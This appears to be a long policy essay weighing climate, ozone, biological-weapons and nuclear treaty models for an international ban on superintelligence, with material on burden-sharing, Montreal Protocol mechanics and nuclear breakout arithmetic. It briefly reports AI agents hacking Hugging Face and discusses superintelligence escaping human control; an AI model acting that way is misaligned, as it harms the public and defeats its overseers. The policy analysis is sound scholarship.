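Article 4.7 of the convention is the hardest part to carry over to an AI treaty. It makes developing countries' efforts depend on receiving the promised money, which gives them leverage. When a rich country misses a climate payment, the likely result is some extra emissions. Under an AI treaty with the same clause, a missed payment could release a country from its promise not to build superintelligence, and if MIRI is right about the danger, everyone might die as a result. Negotiators could tie the money to lesser duties, such as reporting, and make the central ban unconditional, but poorer countries would then have less to withhold if the money never came.

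A newer climate device is a fund for loss and damage, meaning harm from climate change that countries fail to prevent or adapt to. Governments agreed to set one up in 2022. A similar fund for AI might be easier to run in one respect, because investigators may be able to trace a breached database to one company's AI agent, whereas nobody can trace a flood to one power station. The fund could compensate victims of cyberattacks and similar harms, but it could not make up for human extinction, so countries would still need to restrain AI.

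Under the Paris approach of nationally determined pledges, each country would publish its own limits on training and its own testing rules, then tighten them every few years. This would be the easiest mechanism for governments that dislike outside control to accept, but the weakest against a catastrophic risk. Serious cuts by half the world's emitters would still reduce warming, but if one of two leading AI powers pledged to halt and the other pledged to carry on, everyone would still be exposed to whatever the second one built.

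### Who argues for this

Very few writers apply differentiated responsibilities to restraint on AI. Most who borrow from climate policy write about how to share AI's benefits or about AI's own carbon emissions.

The clearest exception is the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being of Humanity* (2025). Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the programme behind it, and Chinese institutes supplied most of the writing group. The framework includes a differentiated mechanism for sharing responsibility, modelled on the climate principle. It calls for a system centred on the United Nations that guards against major global risks and secures equality among countries in developing and using AI. It also criticises export controls, the main tool of the nuclear-style plans,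 arguing that they have not effectively stopped AI from spreading and leave less room for cooperation. However, responsibility for AI safety can mean testing models or reporting accidents, which is much less demanding for American and Chinese companies than an order to stop training.

China has reason to favour differentiated responsibilities. Ray credits the principle's adoption in the 1990s to the G77, the main bloc of developing countries, led by China and India, and China never had a Kyoto target. Whether China would count as a later starter in AI depends on the benchmark. Cai and Guan name China and the United States as the two countries where companies produce most models, but by their figures private AI investment in China is about a twenty-third of the American level. They also count around 369 data centres in China, fewer than in Germany or the United Kingdom, though the number of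 data centres is a poor guide to their computing power. The United States would be very unlikely to accept a list that gave China lighter duties.

Two lists would also work badly for other countries. Cai and Guan divide the Global South, a loose term for the world's poorer and less powerful countries, into four groups. Most African Union members put development first, and South-East Asian countries try to balance competing rules. India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates want control over their own technology and regulation, while small island states mostly work within frameworks that others wrote. A single category of "developing country" would give Saudi Arabia the same exemptions as Fiji. Climate negotiators faced this problem too, and at Copenhagen in 2009, according to Ray, they separated the least developed countries and small island states from the rest.

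Cai and Guan propose a multilateral fund for building capacity and "phased governance pathways", a kind of regulatory grace period, for countries that lack it. They care less about representation than about whether a government can evaluate a model, regulate what it buys and obtain computing power. The leaders in AI could grant all of this without slowing their own development of the technology.

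The South Centre, a policy organisation of developing countries, raises a related concern in *Leading Global Artificial Intelligence Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026). Narayanan and Danish, who wrote it, argue that the spread of AI summits has pushed many developing countries' priorities aside, and they want UN bodies to bring the different processes together so that countries share the benefits fairly. Ray explicitly invokes differentiated responsibilities, but she wants developing countries to explore applying the principle to AI's harm to the climate, such as emissions from data centres.

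The legal article *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) draws on a different climate principle, precaution. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration and the climate convention, a lack of scientific certainty does not justify delay when the possible damage is serious or irreversible. The article treats it as unsettled whether precaution obliges states to act against an AI threat or only justifies action they choose to take. In either case, the principle supports restraint but does not determine how states should share the burden.

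*Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026), from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, comes closest to proposing a bargain. It recommends one negotiated roadmap under which governments would adopt a common framework for evaluating frontier models and link governance to equitable access. The roadmap would thus include both safety duties and rewards, although evaluating a model is a much smaller sacrifice than not building it.

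Proposals are scarce, probably because people who want a halt tend to model it on arms control, while most people who write about fairness between countries are trying to get more AI to those who lack it.

### What governments have asked for

Governments' official texts have the same emphasis. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the United Nations (2026) presents as a platform for all governments, met for the first time in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries took part, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. The co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, saw four areas of emerging agreement, which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out:

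- AI holds promise for development if countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity, not access alone.
- Gaps in computing power, skills and infrastructure call for sustained investment and cooperation.
- Governments must protect human rights, and children in particular.
- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

A limit on frontier AI is not on the list.

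The India AI Impact Summit of February 2026 was the first in the series of global AI summits to be held in the Global South. By March, 92 countries had signed its declaration. The South Centre reports that the declaration's themes include secure and trusted AI, but also democratising AI resources, economic growth and access for social empowerment. Frontier AI companies made separate commitments in New Delhi to study how people use AI and to test models across more languages and cultures, though neither commitment would slow a company down.

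The Center on International Cooperation reports that 128 of the 194 statements in the UN General Assembly's September debate raised AI, compared with five delegations four years earlier. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Assembly that AI and climate change were "chapters of the same story, the story of power", and The Straits Times reports his view that developing nations should have an equal voice on both. Days earlier he had named runaway AI, the climate crisis and deepening inequality as three existential threats.

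Guterres's comparison is about power and voice, and does not call for differentiated caps. A year earlier, according to a United Nations transcript of a Security Council session, he cited nuclear arms control and aviation safety as examples of how countries had dealt with destabilising technology. His requests in September 2026 did distinguish between countries, in that he wanted the leaders in AI to do more, and sooner, but he did not ask them to stop. The Journal's *'We will slow down as much as necessary'* reports that he asked those at the forefront of AI to share information about emerging safety risks and cooperate on testing and safeguards, and asked all countries to work towards a multilateral framework with "credible and independent oversight".

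On 23 September the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including the loss of human control. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said the industry must not accept too much risk just because the benefits seemed too great to slow down. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said his company would slow down "as much as necessary" to make each release safe. China's ambassador Fu Cong asked for stronger regulatory frameworks, emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). The American representative, Michael Kratsios, opposed a global regulator and wanted international cooperation to focus on sharing good practice.

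Developing countries used these meetings to ask for access, money, lighter duties and a voice in making the rules. Access was perhaps the most common request. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects many statements, including a call from Bangladesh's prime minister for technology transfer, skills and affordable access to modern technology. Zambia's UN ambassador asked for investment in local engineers and institutions at an event that Zambia and China organised in May (iAfrica, *Zambia and China Push for Inclusive AI Capacity-Building at UN Forum*). China has also built its own channel for such requests. Its World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization started in July 2026 with 29 signatory countries, according to *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (Mills, 2026).

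These requests resemble Article IV of the NPT, except that the governments ask for AI for development and don't offer restraint in exchange. Some may have something else to offer. The Democratic Republic of Congo and South Africa both linked AI to their critical minerals, and the Congolese prime minister named cobalt among his country's. Minerals could give a few countries the leverage they lack in Stafford and Trager's model if they have no AI programme.

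The request for money looks more like the climate regime. At the New Delhi summit, Guterres proposed a global fund of $3 billion for skills, data and affordable computing power in developing countries, which he called less than 1 per cent of a single technology company's annual revenue (News, *UN chief calls for $3B global AI fund to support developing nations*, 2026). The sum is also about 1 per cent of the private AI investment that Cai and Guan report for the United States in 2025. Unlike the climate convention, the proposal has no list of countries that must pay. It appeared in Guterres's 2025 report to the General Assembly on "voluntary financing options", and it is meant to give every country a minimum of AI capacity, not to compensate anyone for holding back.

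Few governments have explicitly asked for lighter duties, since there is no AI treaty to impose any. India came close when its external affairs minister, S. Jaishankar, defended each nation's right to develop its own models and deployment strategies "consistent with its national goals and priorities". This closely resembles the reasoning behind the Paris Agreement's national pledges.

Calls for a voice were as widespread as calls for access. WAM cites UNCTAD's count of 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, that are absent from the major AI governance forums. UNCTAD's *Global collaboration for inclusive and equitable artificial intelligence* warns that this imbalance may undermine the legitimacy and effectiveness of any rules. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said that a technology affecting every state needs rules "that every State has had the opportunity to shape". Guterres made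 the same argument at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July, warning that AI could widen global inequality if countries did not cooperate, according to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026).

On paper, the climate template gives less powerful countries more say. Kyoto's enforcement branch could not adopt a decision without the support of a majority of its members from outside Annex I, whereas the NPT and MIRI's draft both reserve vetoes for the leading powers.

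### Whether these governments want restraint at all

A sceptic could answer that most of these governments want more AI and see no need for anyone to hold back, so a formula for sharing the burden of restraint is useless to them. Plenty of the evidence supports this view. Nigeria's vice president told the General Assembly, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." Argentina's president, Javier Milei, promised not to regulate AI before it causes harm and offered AI companies tax incentives.

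There is also a long-standing suspicion that safety is a pretext. Renata Dwan, a senior fellow at the UN Foundation, worked on the negotiation of the Global Digital Compact, the UN's 2024 agreement on digital cooperation. She told the interviewer Mark Leon Goldberg that some developing countries had asked whether others were using safety to deny them access, and had worried about another non-proliferation treaty. Some scholars also dispute which dangers deserve priority. In *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, Gwagwa and Mollema (2024) argue that people's idea of the worst case depends on their culture. They consider a world in which rich countries and corporations write all the rules a more realistic worst case than a runaway superintelligence.

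Attitudes have begun to shift, however. Dwan sees a growing but very new consensus on the need to talk about safety and risk management. President Erdoğan of Türkiye has called for a UN convention on AI. Pakistan gave the clearest statement of what a reluctant country might accept. Its foreign minister said it takes calls to pace frontier AI seriously, on one condition: "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". This is a stronger position than the one Pakistan's defence minister took at the Security Council a year earlier. The Express Tribune's *Pakistan calls for UN-guided AI to ensure global stability* reports that he warned against AI as a tool of "technological monopoly" and wanted a ban on applications without meaningful human control.

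The climate regime also offers a partial answer to the sceptic. Developing countries joined because developed countries were to act first and they could keep putting growth ahead of emission cuts, not because they wanted to burn less fuel. An AI treaty on the same pattern would need them to agree not to undercut the leaders' halt, for instance by hosting banned training runs, but could let them adopt existing AI as fast as they liked. However, the climate convention's members already agreed that there was a problem. Nigeria's statement suggests that some governments do not yet agree that AI poses one, and better terms alone would not persuade them.

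The American position is a bigger obstacle than Nigeria's or Argentina's to a template that depends on leading countries going first. President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI, and he has compared warnings about AI with warnings about climate change to dismiss both.

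## The cases for a mixed treaty, an equal ban, or no restraint treaty

The climate template depends on leading countries going first, and the nuclear template lets them keep what they have. The 1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer partly avoided both problems. It required all members to phase out the worst chemicals, but gave poorer countries more time and paid their extra costs. Countries that refused to join lost the right to trade those chemicals with members.

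### The Montreal Protocol as a mixed treaty

Manufacturers once put chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam. The gases rise into the upper atmosphere and break down ozone, which shields people and crops from ultraviolet light. Governments first adopted a framework convention, in Vienna in 1985. It obliged them to cooperate on later rules but did not require direct action, as the Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* explains. The Montreal Protocol followed two years later. In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, Villalobos and Maas (2024) think a framework convention may also be the most workable way to govern AI, if it combines a wide scope with specific obligations.

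The Protocol's *Article 5*, in the current text published by the UN Environment Programme, let a developing country delay its cuts by ten years if it used less than 0.3 kilograms of CFCs and halons (chemicals for fighting fires) per person each year. During the delay it could not go above 0.3 kilograms per person, so a country of 50 million people had a ceiling of 15,000 tonnes a year. When its cuts began, it measured them against that ceiling or its average use in 1995 to 1997, whichever was lower. A country could therefore get a larger allowance by using more in those three years, but only up to the ceiling.

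Governments agreed in London in 1990 that richer countries would give up CFCs by 2000, and the delay gave developing countries until 2010. The richer countries later brought their own deadline forward to 1996, which widened the gap to fourteen years.

An AI treaty could define latecomers by compute per person in the same way, which would avoid some of the argument over whether to list China as one. But compute per person is a poor guide to danger, because a country with a billion people could own some of the world's largest data centres and still fall below the limit.

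The London meeting also replaced Article 10, on technical assistance, with a new article that set up the Multilateral Fund. Richer countries pay into the fund, which covers the agreed extra costs of compliance. If a refrigerator factory would have spent $2 million on new CFC equipment but must spend $2.6 million on equipment for another chemical, the fund would pay the $600,000 difference. If the parties cannot reach consensus on a decision about the fund, they need a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of the Article 5 countries and a majority of the others. A negotiating draft published by UNEP called for the quick transfer of the best safe substitutes "under fair and most favourable conditions".

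Like the climate convention, Article 5 links developing countries' duties to the help they receive, but it adds a procedure. It says that their ability to comply will depend on finance and technology from other countries. A country that has taken all practicable steps and still cannot comply because this help was inadequate may notify the secretariat in writing at any time. The parties decide what to do at their next meeting, and until then nobody can use the non-compliance procedure against the country. This would suit an AI treaty better than the climate version, because the parties would meet to decide how to respond to a missed payment, which would not by itself release any country from the ban.

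Article 4 penalized countries that stayed out. Members had to stop trading the controlled chemicals with non-members, and later had to refuse listed products from them that contained the chemicals. Non-members would lose their suppliers if they bought CFCs abroad, or their customers if they made them. The original text, which East Germany's law gazette reprinted in *Gesetzblatt GBl DDR Teil 2 1989 Seite 182* (1989), allowed imports from a non-member if the parties found that it fully complied with the rules and it had submitted data to prove it. Belfield's chip agreement has a similar route for countries to regain access.

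The trade ban alone does not seem to have been enough to bring in the largest developing countries. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after governments had agreed on the fund. Every UN member eventually joined. In their 2022 scientific assessment, the World Meteorological Organization and UNEP reported that the ozone layer was on course to return to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. By 2022, countries had phased out nearly 99 per cent of the ozone-depleting substances controlled by the Protocol. The fund spent roughly $4 billion over its first thirty years, which is very little for a result of that size. CFCs also trap heat, so the phase-out slowed global warming too, which explains the title of Zaelke's *How the Montreal Protocol Saved the World Twice*.

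The first substitutes also turned out to be harmful. HCFCs damage the ozone layer, though less than CFCs do, so governments set another schedule to phase them out. Developing countries had to freeze their use of HCFCs in 2013 at the average for 2009 and 2010, and cut it to 32.5 per cent of that level by 2025. They must reach zero in 2030, apart from a small allowance for uses such as servicing old equipment. HFCs do not damage the ozone layer, but they warm the climate. Developing countries have until the mid-2040s to cut HFCs to 15 or 20 per cent of a baseline, depending on which of two schedules applies to them.

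### Whether AI resembles CFCs

People usually credit the Protocol's success to the small number of producers, the availability of substitutes and the modest cost.

A few chemical companies, of which DuPont was the largest, made most of the world's CFCs. The production of advanced AI chips is even more concentrated, so a trade ban modelled on Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol could be effective. But DuPont and its competitors could also make the replacements for CFCs, and the ban created a market for them. A halt to frontier AI would leave Nvidia and OpenAI with no obvious replacement to sell.

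The biggest difference is that more capable AI models have no substitute. People who buy a refrigerator do not care which gas keeps their food cold, but people who pay for a more capable AI model want the capability itself, which is also what makes the model dangerous. The specialised systems and existing models that MIRI's draft would allow could do some of the same jobs, but they cannot replace a system whose main attraction is that it can do work nobody planned for.

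A supporter of the Montreal approach could answer that substitutes for many uses of CFCs were not ready in 1987 either, and that the deadline gave companies a reason to develop them. An AI treaty might likewise give companies a reason to develop safer kinds of general AI, with a fund to pay for the research. That research would be worth funding, but chemists in 1987 knew what a replacement had to do and could test whether it harmed ozone. Nobody has an equivalent test for whether a superintelligence would stay under human control.

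The cost is also much higher. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence*, a talk on MIRI's treaty work, put the market for CFCs at about $10 billion around the time of the Protocol and Nvidia's stock at $4 trillion. That 400-fold difference compares a market with the value of a company's shares. A closer comparison is Nvidia's sales, which were about $130 billion in the year to January 2025, or thirteen times the CFC market. Scher's rough guess for the difference was one and a half orders of magnitude, or about thirty times. Even thirteen times would make full compensation hard to finance, and it leaves out what customers hope to do with the chips.

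The ten-year delay is the feature least suited to AI. Low-consuming countries could keep using CFCs for another decade because each extra tonne did limited harm. A frontier AI treaty could safely delay only lesser duties, and the same limit applies to the climate template's longer deadlines.

### One rule for everyone

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, binds every party to the same ban, with no separate class of latecomers or lawful holders. Under Article I, parties promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire germs or toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. Article II gave countries that had such weapons nine months to destroy them or convert them to peaceful use. Under Article X, parties promise the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information for peaceful purposes, in wording close to Article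 IV of the NPT.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* applies the same idea to AI. Its draft Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence would ban the development of AI systems above an agreed level of compute, whoever built them. The parties would also prepare emergency plans, protect whistleblowers, and negotiate over an agency to enforce the ban. MIRI's draft centres on a similar ban but gives two countries special powers.

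Supporters of an equal ban can tell a reluctant government that the United States and China would have to give up everything it gives up. That answers much of Pakistan's worry about gatekeeping. To persuade the United States and China themselves, supporters can use Scher's argument that a nuclear weapon gives its owner an advantage over its opponents, whereas a misaligned superintelligence, one that pursues goals its makers did not intend, would kill its owner along with everyone else. If he is right, the two countries would be giving up something they could not safely use.

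Germ weapons were easier to give up because the United States had already renounced them in 1969 and both superpowers had nuclear weapons to rely on. No leading country regards frontier AI as a weapon it can do without.

An equal rule about what countries may build next would also leave them unequal in what they already have. Suppose country A owns a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, country B's best model used 10²³, and a new treaty forbids both from training above 10²⁴. B can improve its models until it reaches the limit. A cannot train another model with as much compute as its best one, but it can keep using that model and selling access to it. Before the treaty, A had to keep investing to stay ahead, because rivals were catching up and its older models were going out of date. Under the treaty, A's lead could last as long as the ban without any spending on new models.

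If negotiators followed the Biological Weapons Convention strictly, A would have to delete its best model. That would be fair between A and B, but clinics and businesses in B that relied on the model would lose it too. Negotiators could instead build on that convention's Article X and require A to offer B the model on the same terms as A's own citizens. B would then have equal use of the model, but A could still end that access by switching off the servers.

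Neither remedy would remove A's advantage in chips. If A can run a million copies of a permitted model and B can run a thousand, A will get far more research, software and military planning from the model. A would also keep the engineers who know how to build models beyond the limit, and could exceed the limit sooner than B if the treaty collapsed.

Scher would let countries keep running models and doing small experiments because, to his knowledge, nobody had yet trained a dangerous model. If somebody had, he said, the line would have to be drawn elsewhere. He said this in August 2025, eleven months before OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. Deleting the leaders' best models might now matter for safety as well as fairness.

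The Convention's worst weakness is its lack of verification, which has little to do with equality. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compared five security agreements and found that the Convention had no formal process for inspection or verification. The Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme until defectors exposed it. The United States rejected one proposed method of verification because it might reveal companies' proprietary information, an objection that AI companies would surely raise too. Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance* also lists the Convention's enforcement mechanisms as limited.

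But an equal ban can be stronger than this. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, also forbids every member to possess the weapons and requires members to destroy existing stocks. Unlike the biological convention, however, it has an organisation that can send inspectors to any member state and supports the peaceful uses of chemistry, as Wasil and colleagues describe. Syria lost some of its rights as a member after it used chemical weapons and failed to comply with inspections. An AI treaty could combine the biological convention's equal rule with the chemical convention's inspections.

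### The argument against restricting AI's spread

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) that restricting the spread of AI is the wrong aim. They expect AI to change the world slowly, as electricity did, because people have to build products around it and reorganise their work. They use "nonproliferation" for any policy that limits how many actors can obtain powerful AI, including export controls, licences and bans on open-weight models.

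They doubt that governments could enforce such limits. Many organisations already know how to build capable models, and training costs are insignificant for a state and keep falling as methods improve and hardware gets cheaper. As more people become able to train a given model, governments would need ever harsher measures to stop them.

They also think nonproliferation would create new dangers. If a few companies supplied the models behind most software, one flaw could expose all of it, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. A society that relied on keeping AI scarce would be badly prepared if someone stole a model. This objection applies most directly to plans in which a club of countries keeps frontier AI. An equal ban would not concentrate new development in a few companies, though it would face the same enforcement problems.

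Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, which means preparing society to limit and absorb harm wherever it comes from. They would guard against biological attacks by screening orders for synthetic biology materials and tracking access to dangerous ones. They would guard against cyberattacks by paying people to report software flaws and giving hospitals, schools and power grids AI tools to test their own systems.

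They also argue on political grounds that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe are personal judgments that can differ by orders of magnitude. MIRI's supporters could reply that companies are imposing a risk on the public based on an equally contested belief that the risk is small.

In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan returned to the subject in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. They grant that nuclear nonproliferation was at least somewhat enforceable, because bombs depend on enriched uranium. They see no such bottleneck for AI and say adversaries can match the best models within months. They call American export controls on chips a modest intervention, but doubt they can keep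 dangerous capabilities from spreading. Each new digital technology might also call for another set of controls, while a nuclear regime did not need rebuilding every few years.

That followers are only months behind is a strong objection to a plan to stay ahead of rivals, but a weaker one to a halt. Followers catch up quickly partly by learning from leaders, so they would have less to learn from if a treaty stopped the leaders. They could still pass the limit on their own as training became cheaper, though probably more slowly.

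Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the American government has done little to build resilience, and that early internet attacks caused serious damage before defences improved. They think governments should get better at ordinary policymaking, which is sensible but may take longer than developing the next few generations of AI.

### What would change the sceptics' minds

Much of this dispute is about what AI will become. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, writes that people who expect a technological revolution on the scale of the industrial one naturally want everyone to share in it, while those who think superintelligence could destroy the world within three years naturally want AI companies to stop. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in their original essay that if future AI is a superintelligence, nonproliferation seems appealing and possibly even necessary. Naam (2026), in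 *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, argues that wide access to AI is safer because concentrated power is the greatest risk, but says he would reconsider if he believed that an AI model by itself could pose a material risk of extinction.

One reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology* by oliviahelens, accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about jobs in 2035. It argues that the more important question is whether AI could change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology has. That may be a good objection to the word "normal", but it does not show that a treaty would work better than resilience.

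Recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI that then builds still better AI, is a more useful test. In a July 2026 talk at a machine-learning conference, published as *What will be left for us to work on* (2026), Narayanan said that his framework holds "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, such as one that recursive self-improvement might cause. In September he wrote that a fully closed loop, in which people no longer have enough points of oversight, is arguably a more important and tractable target for regulation than compute thresholds or superintelligence. He still does not expect such a loop to lead to superintelligence by itself, because other bottlenecks lie outside the laboratory.

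Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but was writing in a personal capacity, makes a similar distinction in *Iron Makes Iron*, published in Hyperdimensional in November 2026. He was responding to a study by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The study found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate. Ball calls this weak recursion, in which a technology helps people make more of it, as iron tools helped smiths make iron. In strong recursion, AI would plan and build its successor by itself, and he sees almost no evidence of that.

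Ball wants laws worldwide that keep people in actual control of AI development, and he supports outside evaluators and audits, but he opposes a ban on using AI to improve AI. He compares fear of that practice to the climate movement, which he thinks moved from opposing carbon emissions to opposing energy use and growth in general. This matters for anyone borrowing from climate policy, because a treaty with too broad a target could lose people who would have supported a narrow one.

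Narayanan and Ball oppose broad limits on AI but accept that there is at least one thing developers should not do, which a narrow treaty could ban. Compliance would be hard to check, because a company could keep people nominally in charge of research they no longer understood.

### The dispute over the nuclear analogy

Other critics object to the comparison with nuclear weapons. Their main complaint, Hatz (2025) reports in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, is that nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology while AI is a general-purpose one. They add that software is hard to detect, that private companies do most AI development, and that governments disagree about the risks in a way they did not after Hiroshima.

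Hatz, a researcher at Uppsala University, reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history to make recommendations about AI. She concludes that the analogy can be useful even if AI and nuclear technology are not closely similar. She describes several ways researchers use it, including borrowing concepts from nuclear strategy. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, adapted mutual assured destruction into a proposal that rival powers deter each other by threatening to sabotage attempts at superintelligence.

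Ord studied how Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project and concluded that an AI project with equally tight security would still leak its key ideas. A leading project that put off safety research until the last moment would therefore have little time to do it before rivals caught up. Officials in the 1940s also seriously discussed handing all dangerous nuclear work to an international body, so researchers can propose something as ambitious for AI without seeming absurd.

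Inspectors cannot track software as easily as they can measure uranium, so several of the works propose controls on chips. Baker argues that such controls could make checking an AI treaty about as manageable as checking nuclear ones, if governments develop the methods in time.

The review is better evidence of how researchers use the analogy than of whether their recommendations are right. Hatz included only works that drew on a nuclear case or theory and made recommendations for AI, so she would have excluded a paper that examined the comparison and found nothing to recommend. She also distinguishes the uses she defends from direct policy transfer, which would require much closer similarity. Her argument therefore gives negotiators good reason to study the NPT but much less reason to copy its clauses.

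## Whether dangerous AI can be separated from useful AI

Designers of AI treaties most want to copy the NPT's provision for sharing nuclear technology for peaceful use. Such sharing is safe only if a country cannot easily turn what it receives into what it promised not to build. Nuclear technology only partly meets that condition, as uranium shows.

### How far reactor fuel is from bomb material

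About 7 in every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium are uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. Nearly all the rest are uranium-238. Most power reactors run on fuel with 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235, while bomb makers want about 90 per cent. An enrichment plant raises the share of uranium-235 by removing uranium-238, usually in centrifuges.

An enrichment plant must remove most of the unwanted atoms before uranium can fuel these reactors. Natural uranium contains about 7 atoms of uranium-235 in every 1,000. If the plant loses none of those 7, it must remove 825 atoms of uranium-238 to reach 4 per cent, which leaves 7 in 175. To reach 90 per cent, it must remove only about 167 more, which leaves 7 in roughly 8.

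Counting atoms exaggerates the point a little, because the later ones take more effort to remove. Engineers measure the effort in separative work units:

work = P × V(p) + W × V(w) − F × V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x ÷ (1 − x))

P, W and F are the kilograms of product, waste and feed, and p, w and f are the fractions of uranium-235 in each. The table applies the formula to 25 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 per cent, roughly enough for one bomb. The calculation is for a plant whose waste contains 0.3 per cent uranium-235 and which reuses any leftovers from the later steps. The last column is for a small plant that does 5,000 units of work a year.

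| Starting material | Amount needed | Work already done | Work still to do | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium (0.7%) | 5,500 kg | 0% | 4,820 units | 50 weeks |
| Reactor fuel (4%) | 680 kg | 74% | 1,240 units | 13 weeks |
| 20% enriched | 116 kg | 92% | 390 units | 4 weeks |
| 60% enriched | 38 kg | 98% | 100 units | 1 week |

A country could lawfully make 680 kilograms of reactor fuel under inspection, expel the inspectors, and enrich the fuel further for a bomb, which is called breakout. A very small plant would need 13 weeks to produce the bomb material, instead of the 50 it would need without that fuel. Rearranging the centrifuges and building the weapon would take extra time, but a plant that supplies one large power reactor does about 100,000 units of enrichment work a year and could produce the material in under five days.

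Countries can avoid most of this danger by importing their fuel. Cleary's *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making* describes how the United States required the United Arab Emirates in 2009, and later Taiwan, to give up making nuclear fuel in return for civilian cooperation. Reactors also produce plutonium, but extracting it from the used fuel requires a separate reprocessing plant. Nuclear technology therefore has a usable dividing line between running a reactor and making or reprocessing its fuel, but the NPT does not draw it, since Article IV allows both.

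### Whether civilian help has spread nuclear weapons

*Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009) examined more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements from 1950 to 2000 and found that countries receiving civilian nuclear assistance were more likely to start weapons programmes and to acquire weapons. This held even for assistance that looks harmless, such as training scientists or supplying research reactors, and Fuhrmann concluded that "proliferation-proof" assistance does not exist.

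*Matthew Fuhrmann's "Atomic Assistance"* (2012), a summary of his book, argues that civilian nuclear help lowers the cost of a bomb, and that the effect is strongest when the recipient later goes through an international crisis. India's 1974 test used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had provided in the 1950s for exclusively peaceful use. The head of South Africa's nuclear explosives programme in the 1970s had trained in the United States under Atoms for Peace. Germany and Japan also received help and built large nuclear industries, but did not actively pursue a bomb.

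The IAEA also gives technical help, paid for partly by the states that most want to stop proliferation. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, reviews the first systematic study of this help, published by Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow in 2014. They counted each country's active IAEA projects from 1972 to 2000 and separated out those on the front end of the fuel cycle (finding uranium, making fuel, and designing and running reactors). The average country had 0.7 such projects. An increase to 4.1 raised the estimated chance of a country having a weapons programme in a given year more than fivefold, from 0.14 to 0.75 per cent. Once Brown and Kaplow accounted for IAEA projects, help from individual countries no longer made a statistically significant difference.

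Part of this link must be reverse causation, because a government that already wants a bomb has good reason to ask for help with uranium. Brown and Kaplow tried to separate the two directions of causation by looking at projects from three years earlier. These still weakly predicted which countries would start a weapons programme, but not which would continue one.

Miller asked a narrower question, whether countries that build nuclear power stations go on to seek weapons, and found little evidence that they do. Twenty-eight countries had power reactors running or under construction at some point up to 2009 and never pursued a bomb. Among the countries that did pursue one, the energy programme came first in only five, and only Argentina had a reactor operating before its weapons programme began.

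Miller's statistics cover 1954 to 2000. Countries with a working power reactor started weapons programmes in 0.17 per cent of years, against 0.25 per cent for those without. If reactors under construction also count, the rate is higher for countries with reactors, at 0.51 per cent against 0.20. After Miller adjusted for wealth and industry, the odds of starting a weapons programme were 40 per cent higher for countries with energy programmes, a difference that chance could easily explain. Industrial capacity multiplied the odds by about seven. Among countries that did seek weapons after 1954, four of the nine with energy programmes got them, and so did three of the eight without.

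The 0.51 per cent rate reflects only four weapons programmes in 780 country-years, and the 0.17 per cent rate only one programme. Miller acknowledges that his tests have limited power, and they cannot rule out a moderate effect.

Miller's explanation is more useful for thinking about AI than his coefficients. A nuclear power programme gives foreign intelligence agencies activity to monitor and supplier countries trade they can cut off. American intelligence underestimated the progress of weapons programmes in 15 per cent of declassified assessments when the country also had an energy programme, and in 52 per cent when it did not. The United States imposed sanctions in 29 per cent of the years in which countries pursued weapons alongside an energy programme, compared with 9 per cent of the years in which they pursued weapons without one. Most countries with reactors also depend on others for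 fuel. When Miller wrote, 31 countries ran nuclear power stations, but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor.

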